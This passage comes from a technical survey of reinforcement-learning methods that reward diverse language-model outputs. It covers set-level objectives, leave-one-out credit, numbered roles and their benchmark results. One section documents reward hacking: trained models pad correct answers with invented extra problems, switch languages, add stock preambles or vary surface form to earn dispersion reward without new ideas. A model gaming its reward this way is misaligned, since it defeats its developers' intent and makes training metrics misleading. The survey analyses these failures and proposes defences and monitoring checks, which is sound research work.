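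On larger tasks, the baseline was training on the reward alone. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on Dolly, a collection of everyday instructions, the method raised the average reward from 5.65 to 5.92, the reward for the best of ten answers from 8.39 to 8.74, and the share of distinct four-word sequences from 0.64 to 0.69. On grade-school maths, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved slightly fewer problems than GRPO in one attempt (76.3% compared with 76.8%) but more within ten attempts (91.2% compared with 87.9%).

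A token-entropy bonus, a much simpler method, did slightly better on the maths problems (77.0% and 92.6%) but lowered the reward on Dolly to 4.71. DQO was therefore more consistent, and raising $\alpha$ to 5 brought its maths results to 77.7% and 93.3%. Small differences on Dolly mean little, since the same DQO settings scored 5.92 in one comparison and 6.56 in another.

Most of these diversity measures count shared words, so they can't show whether the answers contain more ideas. Human ratings give some evidence that DQO's answers are more diverse. People preferred them for diversity on 17 of 18 prompts and were undecided on the other.

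The determinant measures the number of independent directions in the embedding space, not the number of ideas, so it penalizes stories that combine two themes, as mean distance does. Suppose the embeddings of a ghost story and a smuggling story are at right angles, and the embedding of a story that blends them lies halfway between. A set of three ghost stories and three smuggling stories has a log-determinant of 2.77, whereas a set of two ghost stories, two smuggling stories and two blends has 2.71. The penalty is far smaller than under mean distance, which falls from 0.60 to 0.42.

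Every set-level objective also has a limit. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues derive an ideal in which the probability of a set is proportional to the squared volume that its embeddings span, after each embedding is scaled according to the response's reward and its probability under the reference model. Choosing one response then makes similar ones less likely. A model that answers a prompt several times independently can't do this, because each answer doesn't depend on the others. Even if the model is equally likely to give each of four ideas, four independent answers contain only 2.7 different ideas on average.

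### Average reward times diversity

In DQO and SetPO, dispersion is added to quality. Hamid and colleagues multiply the two at the level of the set, in what they call a polychromic objective:

$$f(y_1,\dots,y_n) = \left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(y_i)\right) d(y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

Both factors lie between 0 and 1, and $d$ measures the diversity of the whole set. A set scores poorly if it contains eight copies of one correct answer or eight different wrong answers.

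They first tested it on small networks that steer an agent through rooms in a grid world, where two attempts counted as different if they passed through different sets of rooms. On a task that involved picking up objects, the polychromic version of PPO, the algorithm GRPO is based on, succeeded in 63.2% of attempts. Ordinary PPO succeeded in 33.4%, and the best baseline, which had an exploration bonus, in 56.0%. On another task, polychromic PPO reached 47.0% and the best baseline 47.8%. When they moved the agent's starting point to a different room, polychromic PPO still succeeded more often than the other methods on all five tasks.

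Poly-EPO, from Orney and colleagues, applies this objective to language models. The language-model judge described earlier groups the responses into strategy clusters, and the diversity factor is the number of different clusters in the set divided by $n$. Scoring all 70 subsets then takes only simple arithmetic.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 maths problems and measured pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in $k$ attempts. Poly-EPO improved pass@k by up to 20% on the test sets. GRPO beat the untrained model at small $k$, but from about 32 attempts the untrained model solved more problems. The number of strategies among the correct answers began to fall after roughly 200 steps of GRPO, while under Poly-EPO it kept rising. In two artificial tasks with unlimited valid strategies, Poly-EPO found more than five times as many successful strategies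 as GRPO.

The most informative baseline used the same judge and clusters but added a per-response bonus that was larger for responses in smaller clusters. The number of correct strategies stayed about level, and like GRPO, this baseline did worse than the untrained model at high $k$. This suggests that the way of assigning credit matters, not just the presence of a diversity signal. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the bonus's effect depends on its weight, and Poly-EPO also normalized the loss for response length differently from the GRPO baseline.

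A set's score can encourage variety without including a diversity measure. In *SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026), a model writes several solutions and then a final answer based on a subset of them. A subset's score is how often the final answer is correct, and each solution gets credit from the subsets that contain it. Solutions that repeat one another add little that the model can use in the final answer, so varied solutions are more useful.

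With the same number of training tokens per problem, SPIRAL scaled pass@k up to eleven times as efficiently as GRPO. When the models repeatedly combined their own solutions, SPIRAL was up to 13.5% more accurate. Under simple majority voting, the two were about equal. SPIRAL needs a way to check the final answer, so it suits maths and code better than stories.

### When a wrong but different answer earns credit

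The product behaves differently for a set than for a single response. For example, a set of three answers to a maths problem might contain two identical correct answers and a wrong answer at distance 1 from both.

Suppose first that each answer earns its quality times its own dispersion, as in DARLING. The correct answers have a mean distance of 0.5 and earn 0.5 each, and the wrong one earns $0\times1 = 0$. Now apply the polychromic score to pairs, with distance as the diversity factor. The two correct answers together score $1\times0 = 0$, and each mixed pair scores $0.5\times1 = 0.5$. Subtracting the averages gives these credits:

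| Credit | Each correct answer | The wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality times own dispersion | +0.17 | −0.33 |
| Polychromic score on pairs | −0.08 | +0.17 |

The signs are opposite. The wrong answer adds diversity to every pair it is in, and its partner supplies the correctness. The usual update ignores this effect because it treats each response's reward as fixed. When the reward is mean distance, this omission only halves the step, but when the reward is a product, it changes which answers training favors.

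Poly-EPO's own diversity factor softens the effect, because a set with a single strategy still scores $1/n$ instead of 0. In the example, all three pairs then score 0.5 and nobody gets any credit. With its actual settings, the effect returns. Suppose seven of eight answers are correct and share a strategy. The eighth gets the following credit:

| The eighth answer | Credit |
|---|---|
| Correct, new strategy | +0.125 |
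| Wrong, new strategy | +0.063 |
| Wrong, same strategy | −0.031 |

A wrong answer that uses the familiar method therefore still becomes less likely, while a wrong answer that tries a new method becomes more likely. A per-response bonus could have the same effect only with a large weight. In this group, the bonus in Orney and colleagues' baseline would need a weight above 1.02, and the required weight grows as the model becomes more accurate.

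They consider this the main advantage of the method. Their example is a programming problem in which a model tries dynamic programming, a technique that saves and reuses partial results. The first versions fail the tests, and a model that learns only from success would go back to slow exhaustive search. Giving credit to the failed attempts keeps the model trying the better technique until one of them works. This is most useful when the problems are hard and a checker such as Lean can later pick the correct answer from many attempts.

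The hazard is that the credit doesn't stop once there is nothing left to discover. Suppose a problem has one correct strategy, which the model uses with probability $p$, and the only alternative is a wrong one. For sets of four, the expected polychromic score with Poly-EPO's diversity factor is

$$\mathbb{E}[f] = \frac{8p - 4p^4}{16}$$

It is largest at $p = 0.79$, so a fully trained model would keep giving the wrong answer 21% of the time. If a set with a single strategy scored 0, as in the grid-world experiments, the share of wrong answers would be 37%. With two equally common correct strategies, the share falls to about 7%, because correct answers can then supply most of the diversity. These figures leave out the KL penalty, which Orney and colleagues also set to zero.

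A polychromic objective has no dispersion weight to tune, but the set size partly serves the same purpose. If the model has unlimited different wrong approaches, the share of wrong answers that maximizes the objective is zero for sets of two, 33% for sets of four and 43% for sets of eight.

A wrong answer that tries a new strategy doesn't help someone who will read only one answer, and on factual or medical questions it can do harm. A simple safeguard is to leave clusters of incorrect answers out of the diversity count, as Poly-EPO already does for gibberish and bare guesses. In the group of eight, the wrong answer with a new strategy would then get −0.031, the same as any other wrong answer. A developer could train without this restriction while exploration is still useful and add it later. For stories, the same rule would count themes only from responses above a quality threshold.

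A polychromic objective is less likely than an added bonus to teach a model to vary its wrong answers. If every answer in a group is wrong, every set scores 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

### The dispute over leave-one-out credit

DQO and SetPO use leave-one-out credit, which Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues describe as unbiased. Set reinforcement learning excludes it. Hamid and colleagues define that framework by a signal that all members of a set share, and *SPIRAL* calls leave-one-out estimators "strictly precluded". Their reason is that a set's value can come from several responses together, and then removing one doesn't show how much each contributed.

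The claim about bias is easy to check. An estimate of the gradient is unbiased if its average over many samples equals the true gradient. In the term for response $i$, leave-one-out credit subtracts $F(Y\setminus\{y_i\})$, which depends only on the other responses. The model draws $y_i$ independently of them, and the average of $\nabla\log\pi(y_i)$ is zero, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[F(Y\setminus\{y_i\})\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i)\right] = 0$$

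The subtraction changes nothing on average. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues are right, and the argument holds for any set score.

Leave-one-out and a shared signal agree on average, even when responses are valuable only in combination, though they can disagree about a single set. Suppose a pair of responses scores 1 only if one gives a hypothesis and the other gives a way to test it. Leave-one-out gives each response full credit, because removing either one reduces the score to 0. If the pair is instead two copies of an answer that is useful on its own, leave-one-out gives neither copy any credit, while a shared signal gives credit to both.

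Variance, or how much the estimate fluctuates from one group to the next, is no reason to avoid leave-one-out credit either. For example, suppose two ideas are equally common and at distance 1, and the set score is mean pairwise distance. In groups of eight, the update to the log-odds between them has a variance of 0.071 with a shared signal and an exact baseline, and 0.036 with leave-one-out credit. In groups of four, the variance is 0.125 with either method.

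What remains is a matter of definition, and even that is less of a divide than it appears. Poly-EPO doesn't give all the members of a group the same credit. It averages over the subsets that contain each response, and this average is itself a leave-one-out contribution. Let $U(Y)$ be the average score of all subsets of size $n$ in a group of $N$. A fraction $n/N$ of the subsets contains response $i$, and the rest are the subsets of the group without it. Splitting the average accordingly and rearranging gives

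$$C_i = \frac{N-n}{n}\left[U(Y) - U(Y\setminus\{y_i\})\right]$$

For eight responses and subsets of four, the factor is 1, so Poly-EPO's credit equals the leave-one-out credit when the set score is the average over all 70 subsets. In the example above, that average is 0.3125 with the wrong answer and 0.25 without it. The difference is 0.0625, shown in the table as 0.063.

Hamid and colleagues object to removing a response from the small set that receives the score, but their own method in effect removes it from the larger group. This helps in practice because the set function only has to score sets of the intended size. The identity is exact only when every subset is scored. SPIRAL has to generate new text to score each subset, so it scores a random selection, and the two credits then agree only on average.

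Other steps do introduce bias. Wang and colleagues replace negative contributions with zero, which discards the signal that a response is redundant. Dividing by a standard deviation also changes the objective, which is one reason to leave it out, as Orney and colleagues do.

### Cost and stability

Set-level credit adds little computation if scoring a set requires no new text. Computing a determinant for a group of fewer than ten responses takes microseconds once the embeddings exist. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues measured 36.2 seconds per training step for DQO and 36.8 for GRPO on maths, and 22.5 and 21.0 respectively on short stories. The conference poster for *SetPO* reports less than 10% extra time. Poly-EPO needs a judge that reads all the responses, but so does a per-response reward based on the same clusters. SPIRAL is the exception because it generates several final answers for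 each subset it scores.

Stability depends mostly on how heavily the set's score penalizes near-copies. In DQO, lowering the weight on the identity matrix from 1 to 0.1 makes this penalty much larger. On Dolly, this change raised the share of distinct four-word sequences from 0.69 to 0.96, but the average reward fell from 6.56 to 3.44. A weight of 0.5 raised diversity without that loss. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the low identity weight reduced the reward only from 6.47 to 6.04, so the identity weight and $\alpha$ need to be tuned together.

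Poly-EPO's minimum diversity of $1/n$ also stabilizes training. When all eight answers share a strategy, DARLING's product gives no signal, but Poly-EPO still separates correct answers from incorrect ones. With sets of four, this signal is a quarter of its usual strength.

For open-ended prompts with reliable cluster labels, a set-level method has little advantage over the per-response score, which takes the same compute and already follows a set-level gradient when added to the quality score. The determinant is worth trying when embeddings are the only measure and the model keeps settling on two ideas during training. The polychromic objective suits hard problems whose answers can be checked automatically, where one success among many attempts is enough.

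## How models earn dispersion without new ideas

A model can make a response differ from the others by including a new idea, but also by changing the language, using an unusual layout or adding a paragraph of irrelevant text. Raising the dispersion score without a new idea is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. For example, Li and colleagues' four-word measure encouraged strange text in maths solutions. Rewards that compare meaning have also led to reward hacking.

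### Text after the answer

Chen and colleagues found the clearest case when they trained a model with DQO, their determinant-based method, on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They prompted the model to put its final answer after a marker, and their only measure of quality was a program that checked this answer. The trained model solved the problem, marked its answer and kept writing. In one response, it correctly answered that Gretchen had 110 coins, then posed a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5 and began to solve that too. The extra text doesn't lower accuracy, because the marked answer is still correct, but anyone who reads a few responses will notice it.

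A rough model shows how much padding can earn. Suppose an embedding is the average of the vectors of the words in a text. All the responses contain the same solution, which takes up a share $s$ of each text, and each response adds its own filler. If the solution and the fillers have vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, the cosine distance between two responses is

$$d = \frac{(1-s)^2}{s^2 + (1-s)^2}$$

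The distance is 0 without filler, 0.1 when filler makes up a quarter of the text, 0.5 at half, and 0.9 at three quarters.

Chen and colleagues first tried multiplying the diversity term by the cosine similarity between the response and the prompt, so that off-topic text would get a smaller reward. The model then wrote filler that resembled the prompt. For example, after correctly solving a problem about Bobby's lunches and breaks at the office, which came to 5 hours, the model made up a problem about walking Bobby's dog and solved that too.

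The rough model suggests why this repair failed. If the solution points in the same direction as the prompt, distance times similarity is 0 for identical answers without filler and peaks at 0.38 when unrelated filler makes up 59% of the text, so adding unrelated filler still raises the reward. The multiplier also encourages the model to keep its filler superficially on topic. At three quarters filler, unrelated filler scores 0.28, while filler with a similarity of 0.5 to the prompt scores 0.36.

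The padding stopped when Chen and colleagues replaced the answer check with a reward model that scored the whole response. They consider this a limitation of DQO, since many reasoning tasks rely on answer checks alone.

### Longer answers and other languages

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, tested which responses should earn a dispersion reward. Their method, DIVER, adds the reward to a correctness score of 0 or 1. They trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on groups of eight solutions and measured dispersion either by word overlap or by the share of a solution's formulas that appear in no other solution in the group. Extra text can raise the dispersion score on both measures. For example, a solution scores 0 on the formula measure if its five formulas all appear in other solutions, but adding fifteen irrelevant formulas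 that the other solutions lack raises its score to 0.75.

They compared four rules:

| Which responses earn dispersion | Response length | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct only | Stayed under control | Best |
| All | Exploded | Fell severely |
| Wrong only | Exploded | Fell severely |
| All, with a length penalty | Growth slowed | Still poor |

The last row shows that length is only part of the problem. The penalty removed the most visible symptom, but the model could still earn the dispersion reward with wrong answers. Hu and colleagues point out that dispersion is easy to achieve on any problem, including difficult ones where correctness is hard to achieve. When they restricted the reward to correct solutions, their models averaged 42.3% and 43.0% on six maths benchmarks under the two measures, compared with 40.7% for a GRPO baseline.

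Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that adding their dispersion reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but the guarantee it relies on does not apply here. The proof uses potential-based shaping, which rewards each step by the change in some score. The usual guarantee requires that score to be the same at every possible ending, and dispersion differs from one response to the next. Over a whole response, the changes add up to the final dispersion score, so the total reward is a weighted sum of correctness and dispersion. Two correct solutions get the same original reward, but the more unusual one gets a higher total. With a large enough weight on dispersion, even a wrong solution could get a higher total than a correct one. The proof is therefore not a reason to omit the other safeguards.

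Models have also learned shortcuts in open-ended tasks. MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, penalizes responses that exceed 512 tokens, use the wrong language, are badly formatted, or leak role labels. A response that mentions the numbered role from its prompt differs from the other responses without containing anything new. Switching language can have a similar effect, because an embedding network trained mainly on English may place a translation far from the original.

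Language switching was severe in GLM-4-9B, one of the models in the study. The researchers raised the weight of the language penalty from 0.1 to 10 or 100 (the paper gives both figures). The original weight was probably too small to matter, because the reward for a response that passes MoDA's gate rises by 5 when the response moves 0.1 farther from its nearest peer.

GLM also began its answers with unnecessary phrases such as "As a model...". Its quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.14 before training to 2.74 after. Removing these preambles raised the score to 3.30, so they accounted for about 40% of the loss. *Forty Shades of Blue* attributes them to the reward model, which tends to favor wordy answers even when the prompt calls for a short one. Here GLM was exploiting the quality reward, so a better distance measure wouldn't have helped.

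### New form, familiar content

Other changes are harder to classify because the responses are readable and some of the variety is real. When *Forty Shades of Blue* asked the untrained Qwen3-8B for a rum cocktail, three of its six answers were a piña colada and three were a margarita, which is normally made with tequila. After MoDA training, the model named six different cocktails. One was a mojito, and three others (the Jungle Drifter, the Midnight Mallard and the Phantom of the Caribbean) all combined dark rum, pineapple juice, lime juice and a sweetener. Another answer presented its recipe as part of the archives of an imaginary world. The training improved the selection, but the names and storytelling varied more than the drinks.

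When Albalak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B directly for quality and dispersion, the form of its answers changed. Asked to describe the first thing a time traveler notices in a new era, the original model wrote a descriptive paragraph. The model trained with DGRPO, which rewards mean embedding distance, replied with one sentence that began "Neon veils the sky, ads flicker in reverse on mirrored walkways". The model trained with DARLING wrote a long numbered analysis with bold headings and invented percentages. The same tendencies appeared across all the test prompts.

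They measured the change in style with function words, such as "the", "of" and "but", which reveal a writer's habits while carrying little of the content. If $P$ and $Q$ are the frequencies of these words in the original and the trained model's answers, and $M$ is the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

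The divergence is 0 when the frequencies match. It was 0.087 for DGRPO, 0.138 for DARLING, and 0.045 when Albalak and colleagues left the answering model unchanged and trained a second model to write hints for it.

The change in form barely affected the quality judge's scores. On the time-travel prompt, the original paragraph scored 98 out of 100, the single sentence 93 and the long analysis 98. The ideas may also have changed along with the form. DGRPO without the extra reward for deviation roughly doubled the original model's 18.1 distinct answers among 64, according to a classifier not used in its training. DARLING's gain was within the margin of error.

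The short answers may be a side effect of embedding distance. Suppose a text's embedding is the average of the vectors of $m$ details, and each vector gives equal weight to the common topic and to the detail itself. Averaging preserves the topic, while the individual parts, which point in different directions, partly cancel. Two texts with entirely different details are then

$$d = \frac{1}{m+1}$$

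apart. The distance is 0.5 for texts with one detail each and 0.1 for texts with nine, so a model can spread its answers out by saying less. This is the opposite of what happened on GSM8K, where the added text had nothing to do with the shared topic.

The quality term in DGRPO did little to discourage short answers. It passes the reward model's score through a logistic function centered at −5, so a score of 0 gives a quality reward of 0.993 out of 1. DARLING uses the raw score, so its quality reward keeps rising as the score does. Its reward model is from the same family as the one that gave wordy answers higher scores in MoDA, so the quality reward is a likely source of DARLING's long, formatted answers. DARLING also trained for ten epochs and DGRPO for two, which gave DARLING more time to drift from its starting behavior.

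### Why the shortcuts work

All these cases arise because the distance measure responds to features that the quality check ignores or even favors, such as length, language, layout or trailing text. Changing a feature that the check ignores avoids the risk of trying a new idea, which may turn out worse than the familiar one and lose quality reward.

Models have the strongest incentive to use these shortcuts when a group's answers are all right or all wrong, because only dispersion then makes the responses' rewards differ. This fits both the padding on GSM8K, where easy problems produce many all-right groups, and the long wrong answers in Hu and colleagues' experiment, where hard problems produce many all-wrong groups.

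A dispersion reward usually corrects itself, because an idea earns less as more responses use it. This doesn't work against random filler, which can be different in every response and so keeps earning reward however common filler becomes.

Set-level rewards have the same weakness, as DQO's failure on GSM8K shows. If one of four identical correct solutions is padded with filler until half of its text is irrelevant, DQO's leave-one-out credit in the rough model above is 0.49 for the padded solution and 0.26 for each of the others. Poly-EPO should be less vulnerable because it uses a strategy judge, not because it gives credit to sets.

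### Defences and their gaps

**Scoring the whole response.** A reward model that scores the whole response can penalize irrelevant text attached to an answer, and this was enough to stop the padding in Chen and colleagues' experiment. It doesn't help if the reward model gives high scores to the unwanted feature, as with GLM's preambles, or if dispersion has too much weight. In one GSM8K setting, lowering DQO's identity weight from 1 to 0.1 raised the share of distinct four-word sequences from 0.54 to 0.88 but reduced accuracy in one attempt from 76.7% to 63.5%. Most of this loss doesn't show up in accuracy within ten attempts, which fell only from 92.7% to 91.3%.

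When only an answer check is available, a builder can discard everything after the marked answer before computing dispersion. The checker should also reject responses with more than one marked answer. The response about Bobby had two, 5 and 14, and evidently was not penalized for the second. Even with these rules, the model can still put filler before the answer. A cruder solution is to measure dispersion only on the opening of each response, but Hu and colleagues found that using the first 200, 500 or 1,000 tokens gave worse results than using the full text.

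**Gating.** A quality gate doesn't prevent unwanted variation among the responses that pass it. The padded answers on GSM8K were correct, so a correctness gate would have let them through. DIVER used a correctness gate without the same problem, possibly because it also caps the dispersion reward and lowers its weight during training. A cap limits how much reward a model can get from padding and is easy to add, but the four-way comparison doesn't show how much it contributed. In MoDA, a gate that relied on a reward model didn't prevent GLM's language switching.

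**Penalties.** A penalty works against a known problem if it outweighs the dispersion gained, but the builder has to know the direction of the problem in advance. MoDA penalizes long responses, whereas Solati Dehkordi and Lampos added a length penalty because their training might otherwise have encouraged shorter stories. A fixed length limit also suits some prompts badly, since 512 tokens is far more than the name of a cocktail needs but tight for a story.

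Penalizing faults is a poor substitute for rewarding the qualities of good work. Albalak and colleagues tested this on the model that writes hints, using one judge that scored hints on positive criteria such as specificity and another that only deducted points for faults. Without a reward for deviation, the fault-finding judge led to slightly better answers (88.9 compared with 88.2), but the number of distinct answers that were also good and unusual fell from 16.1 to 10.4 as the hints became clean and safe.

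Removing a feature before measuring distance is often better than penalizing it afterwards. *Forty Shades of Blue* removes the model's hidden reasoning before computing either reward. In one variant, the prompts required each response to begin with a different fruit name, and the paper removes those names before scoring. A builder can also remove markup, greetings and role labels. The model can still vary them, but doing so doesn't increase the measured dispersion.

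**Meaning-based classifiers.** A classifier trained on human judgements can ignore many differences in wording and layout that change an embedding. But it detects only whether two responses differ, so nonsense can score well. *Forty Shades of Blue* trained a classifier to recognise conceptually distinct responses and used it for evaluation. The highest score in its ablation, 0.656, went to the model trained on dispersion alone, whose accuracy had collapsed under the role prompts, while the full MoDA model scored 0.444. A classifier also can't control features that the quality reward encourages, which may be why DARLING's style changed so much despite its classifier.

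**Labels for chosen attributes.** Solati Dehkordi and Lampos base the reward on story labels, such as genre. They use word overlap and embedding distance only for evaluation, because a model can exploit those measures in training. The reward for each label has a maximum. For genre, a group of stories reaches it when they are spread as evenly as possible over the categories, and making the text stranger does not increase the reward further.

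Names needed an extra safeguard. A story's score for names is essentially one minus the share of other stories that use each name, averaged over the story's names. A story with three names that all the others also use scores 0, but adding nine unique names would raise its score to 0.75. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos therefore count only as many names in the average as the original model typically produces. If that number is three, the story with twelve names still scores 0. Stories without names get the average score of stories with names, so the model gains nothing by leaving names out.

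One design combines attribute labels with a quality gate. A judge checks whether each story follows the prompt, avoids comments about the writing task and reaches an ending. Stories that score below a threshold earn no dispersion reward, and badly malformed ones get a fixed score of −1. This design closes more loopholes than the others, though only for the listed attributes. The judge that assigns the labels is also a model, and a few stock phrases might change a story's label without changing the story much.

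### Monitoring a training run

Every defence has gaps, so a builder should watch for changes that the reward doesn't measure. The simplest way is to sample responses to a fixed set of prompts before training and at every checkpoint, then compare basic statistics.

| Statistic | Warning sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Response length, including the shortest and longest tenth | A steady move in either direction | Padding, or a retreat to one-line answers |
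| Amount of text after the final answer | Any clear increase | Filler that the answer check ignores |
| Share of responses in the prompt's language | A fall | Language switching |
| Headings, lists and bold text per response | A rise on prompts that don't need them | A reward model that favors formatting |
| Most common opening phrases | A new stock phrase or role label | Preambles or leaked prompts |
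| Function-word divergence from the original model | A rise without more distinct ideas | A change of style |

The builder can detect some problems before training starts by scoring a few hundred groups of answers from the starting model and calculating how strongly dispersion correlates with length within each group. A strong correlation in either direction means that the reward will favor longer or shorter answers from the first step.

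A second distance measure, which training never uses, helps to show whether the model has merely adapted to the quirks of the first. Albalak and colleagues trained with one embedding network and tested with another for this reason. Agreement between the two is weak evidence on its own, because length or layout can affect both, and gibberish scores well on both. The second measure therefore needs to be paired with a quality score. A more demanding test is to have another model summarize the idea of each response in one plain sentence, then measure the distances between those sentences. If the full responses have moved much farther apart than the summaries have, most of the gain is in form rather than ideas.

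People still need to read samples, because statistics can only track problems that someone has anticipated. They should read whole groups side by side and write down the idea in each response, which would quickly reveal three nearly identical cocktails under different names. They could choose half of the groups at random and half from those with the highest dispersion rewards, where exploits are most likely to appear. The random sample can be small, since if 5% of responses contain a particular trick, reading 60 random responses gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

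## Letting samples specialise through numbered roles or a separate prompt writer

Each method so far samples its answers independently from one model, so the answers repeat ideas even when all the ideas are equally likely (see the section on set-level objectives). With ten equally likely ideas, six independent answers contain $10 \times (1 - 0.9^6) \approx 4.7$ different ideas on average, whereas six coordinated answers could contain six. A better dispersion reward can't raise this average to six while the answers are still sampled independently.

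The training also affects people who want only one answer. If the model spreads its answers evenly over ten ideas, someone who asks once gets the best idea only a tenth of the time.

MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, gives each sample a numbered role, which lets the samples coordinate. Creative Priming, from Albalak and colleagues, trains a second model to write a hint for each answer and leaves the answering model unchanged.

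### What coordination is worth

Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, work out the benefit for problems that a program can check. Suppose a model has two strategies, which solve a given problem with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. If it uses each strategy for half of its $k$ attempts, it solves the problem with probability

$$1 - (1-p_1)^{k/2}(1-p_2)^{k/2}$$

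If it picks a strategy at random for each attempt, the probability is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{p_1+p_2}{2}\right)^k$$

which is lower whenever $p_1$ and $p_2$ differ. With success rates of 80% and 0% and four attempts, the even split solves the problem 96% of the time and random choice 87%.

The proof assumes that the model has no tendency to pick the better strategy. If it always picked the right one, four independent attempts would succeed 99.8% of the time. If it committed to one strategy per problem and was right half the time, they would succeed about 50% of the time.

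Wu and colleagues found this kind of commitment in models trained on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, using worked examples from two search algorithms. On many test problems, the trained model used one algorithm almost exclusively, even when the training data contained both equally. Training a separate model for each algorithm and splitting the attempts between them raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts by up to 8%. On problems that only one algorithm could reliably solve, the gain was up to 20%.

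Training can teach a model to behave differently for each label. This is more reliable than asking the model to use a particular strategy, since someone has to think of the strategies first, and the model may not follow a request for one it rarely uses.

### Numbered roles

MoDA trains a single model in three steps:

1. For each prompt, it samples one response with "You are role 1" in the system prompt (the instructions that precede the user's message), another with "You are role 2", and so on up to role 6.
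2. It measures the distance from each response to the nearest of the other five, and combines this with quality through the gate described earlier.
3. GRPO compares the six rewards and updates the model that all the roles share.

After training, a user can run each role once to get several answers, or leave the role out to get one. *Forty Shades of Blue* uses numbered roles so that nobody has to decide in advance which perspectives are useful. It uses six because that group size fitted best on four GPUs.

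A simple model shows why the roles should come to favour different ideas. Suppose two answers are at distance 0 if they share an idea and 1 if they don't. An idea's expected score under one role is then the probability that none of the other five roles gives it. Suppose also that the prompt asks for a rum cocktail and there are ten options. Every role suggests each one 10% of the time, except that role 1 suggests a mojito 15% of the time and the others slightly less often. Under roles 2 to 6, a mojito scores $0.9^4 \times 0.85 = 0.56$ and any other drink scores 0.59, so training makes those roles suggest mojitos less often. The mojito then becomes the highest-scoring drink under role 1, so training increases the initial difference.

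Under the nearest-peer score, independent samples from ten equally likely ideas average 0.59, and this rises to 1 if the roles separate completely. Under mean distance, the score would rise only from 0.9 to 1. The nearest-peer score therefore gives a much stronger incentive to coordinate, which partly makes up for its weakness when groups are large and themes are few.

This depends on the model learning to treat the labels differently, but MoDA has no separate reward for that. Wu and colleagues expected reinforcement learning with labels to need such a reward, and used separate models in their own reinforcement learning experiments.

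In MoDA's printed examples, the roles specialise only partly. When asked for a well-received book, Qwen3-8B before this training named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. After training, the six roles named six different books, although four had "Night" or "Midnight" in the title. When asked for a random chess move in reply to 1. b3, roles 3 and 6 gave the same move in the same words, and role 4 suggested a move for the wrong side.

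When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, up from 18 before training. With six roles, at least one must have named seven or more shades, so much of the variety must come from within the roles.

### How much the roles contribute

The ablations in *Forty Shades of Blue* change the labels but keep the gated reward. One variant uses written personas as roles, such as "You are a skeptical analyst." Another uses a system prompt that tells the model to start its response with a particular fruit name. A third uses "You are Role 1." for every response. Accuracy and distance mean the same as in the earlier comparison of weighted sums.

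| Model | Accuracy without label | Accuracy with label | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no label | 62.9% | – | 0.132 |
| Untrained, six numbered roles | 62.9% | 56.6% | 0.145 |
| Trained, six personas | 70.1% | 66.1% | 0.194 |
| Trained, six fruit names | 69.7% | 67.9% | 0.197 |
| Trained, one role for all | 69.0% | 69.9% | 0.239 |
| Trained, six numbered roles | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

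Without training, role numbers barely increase variety and lower accuracy. The single-role model is the most informative comparison because its samples can't coordinate. It still achieved 84% of the increase in distance from 0.145 to 0.257, so most of the gain came from the gated dispersion reward rather than from having several roles. Six personas and six fruit names did worse than one role, which is hard to explain if coordination matters most.

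However, the comparison may understate what roles can do. In the ten-idea example, perfect coordination raises the average distance only from 0.9 to 1, but it raises the number of distinct ideas in six answers from 4.7 to 6, so counting distinct ideas would be a better test. These variants also trained for only half as long as the main MoDA model, which reached a distance of 0.482 on the same kind of prompt. Without a single-role model trained for as long as the main model, we can't tell whether the advantage of six roles grows with training.

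Training with roles changes the answers a model gives without one, so the claim that leaving out the role restores its normal behavior also needs qualification. Every response in training has a role, so no reward acts directly on answers without one, but those answers depend on the same weights. The change was mostly good for Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy without a role rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, although two multiple-choice tests account for about five sixths of that rise. For GLM-4-9B, accuracy without a role rose from 21.8% to 84.9% on grade-school maths but fell from 68.0% to 52.3% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Anyone who needs a dependable single-answer mode could also train on responses without a role and reward them for quality alone.

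### Rewarding recognizable strategies

Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, also use numbered labels, from "Strategy 1" to "Strategy 5", but they don't measure distance between responses. They reward a response for being typical of its label. For a response with tokens $y_t$ written under label $z$, the extra reward is

$$\sum_t \log\frac{p(y_t\mid z)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{z'} p(y_t\mid z')}$$

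where $N$ is the number of labels and each probability also depends on the prompt and the preceding tokens. The reward is zero if the model would write the response with the same probability under every label. A token that the model would write only under its own label earns $\log 5 = 1.6$.

Shah and colleagues treat this sum as an estimate of mutual information, which is how much a response reveals about the label that produced it. But with five labels, the mutual information for a whole response can't exceed 1.6, while the sum can reach 1.6 for every token. The formula gives all five labels equal weight at each token, even after earlier tokens have made the label obvious. A model can therefore get a higher reward without using a new method, either by writing longer responses or by using a distinctive vocabulary for each label.

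They trained three models on 2,000 grade-school maths problems and tested them on 500 others. The table shows the change in the share of problems solved within five attempts, compared with the untrained model. The results leave out runs in which training failed to improve correctness or the strategy reward stayed near zero.

| Model | Correctness reward only | With strategy reward |
|---|---|---|
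| Qwen2.5-7B | +3.8 points | +7.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.8 points | +3.6 points |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | +5.2 points | −9.8 points |

Llama's gain over the correctness reward is four problems out of 500. Using more than five strategies gave no significant improvement, and the training didn't help on a coding benchmark.

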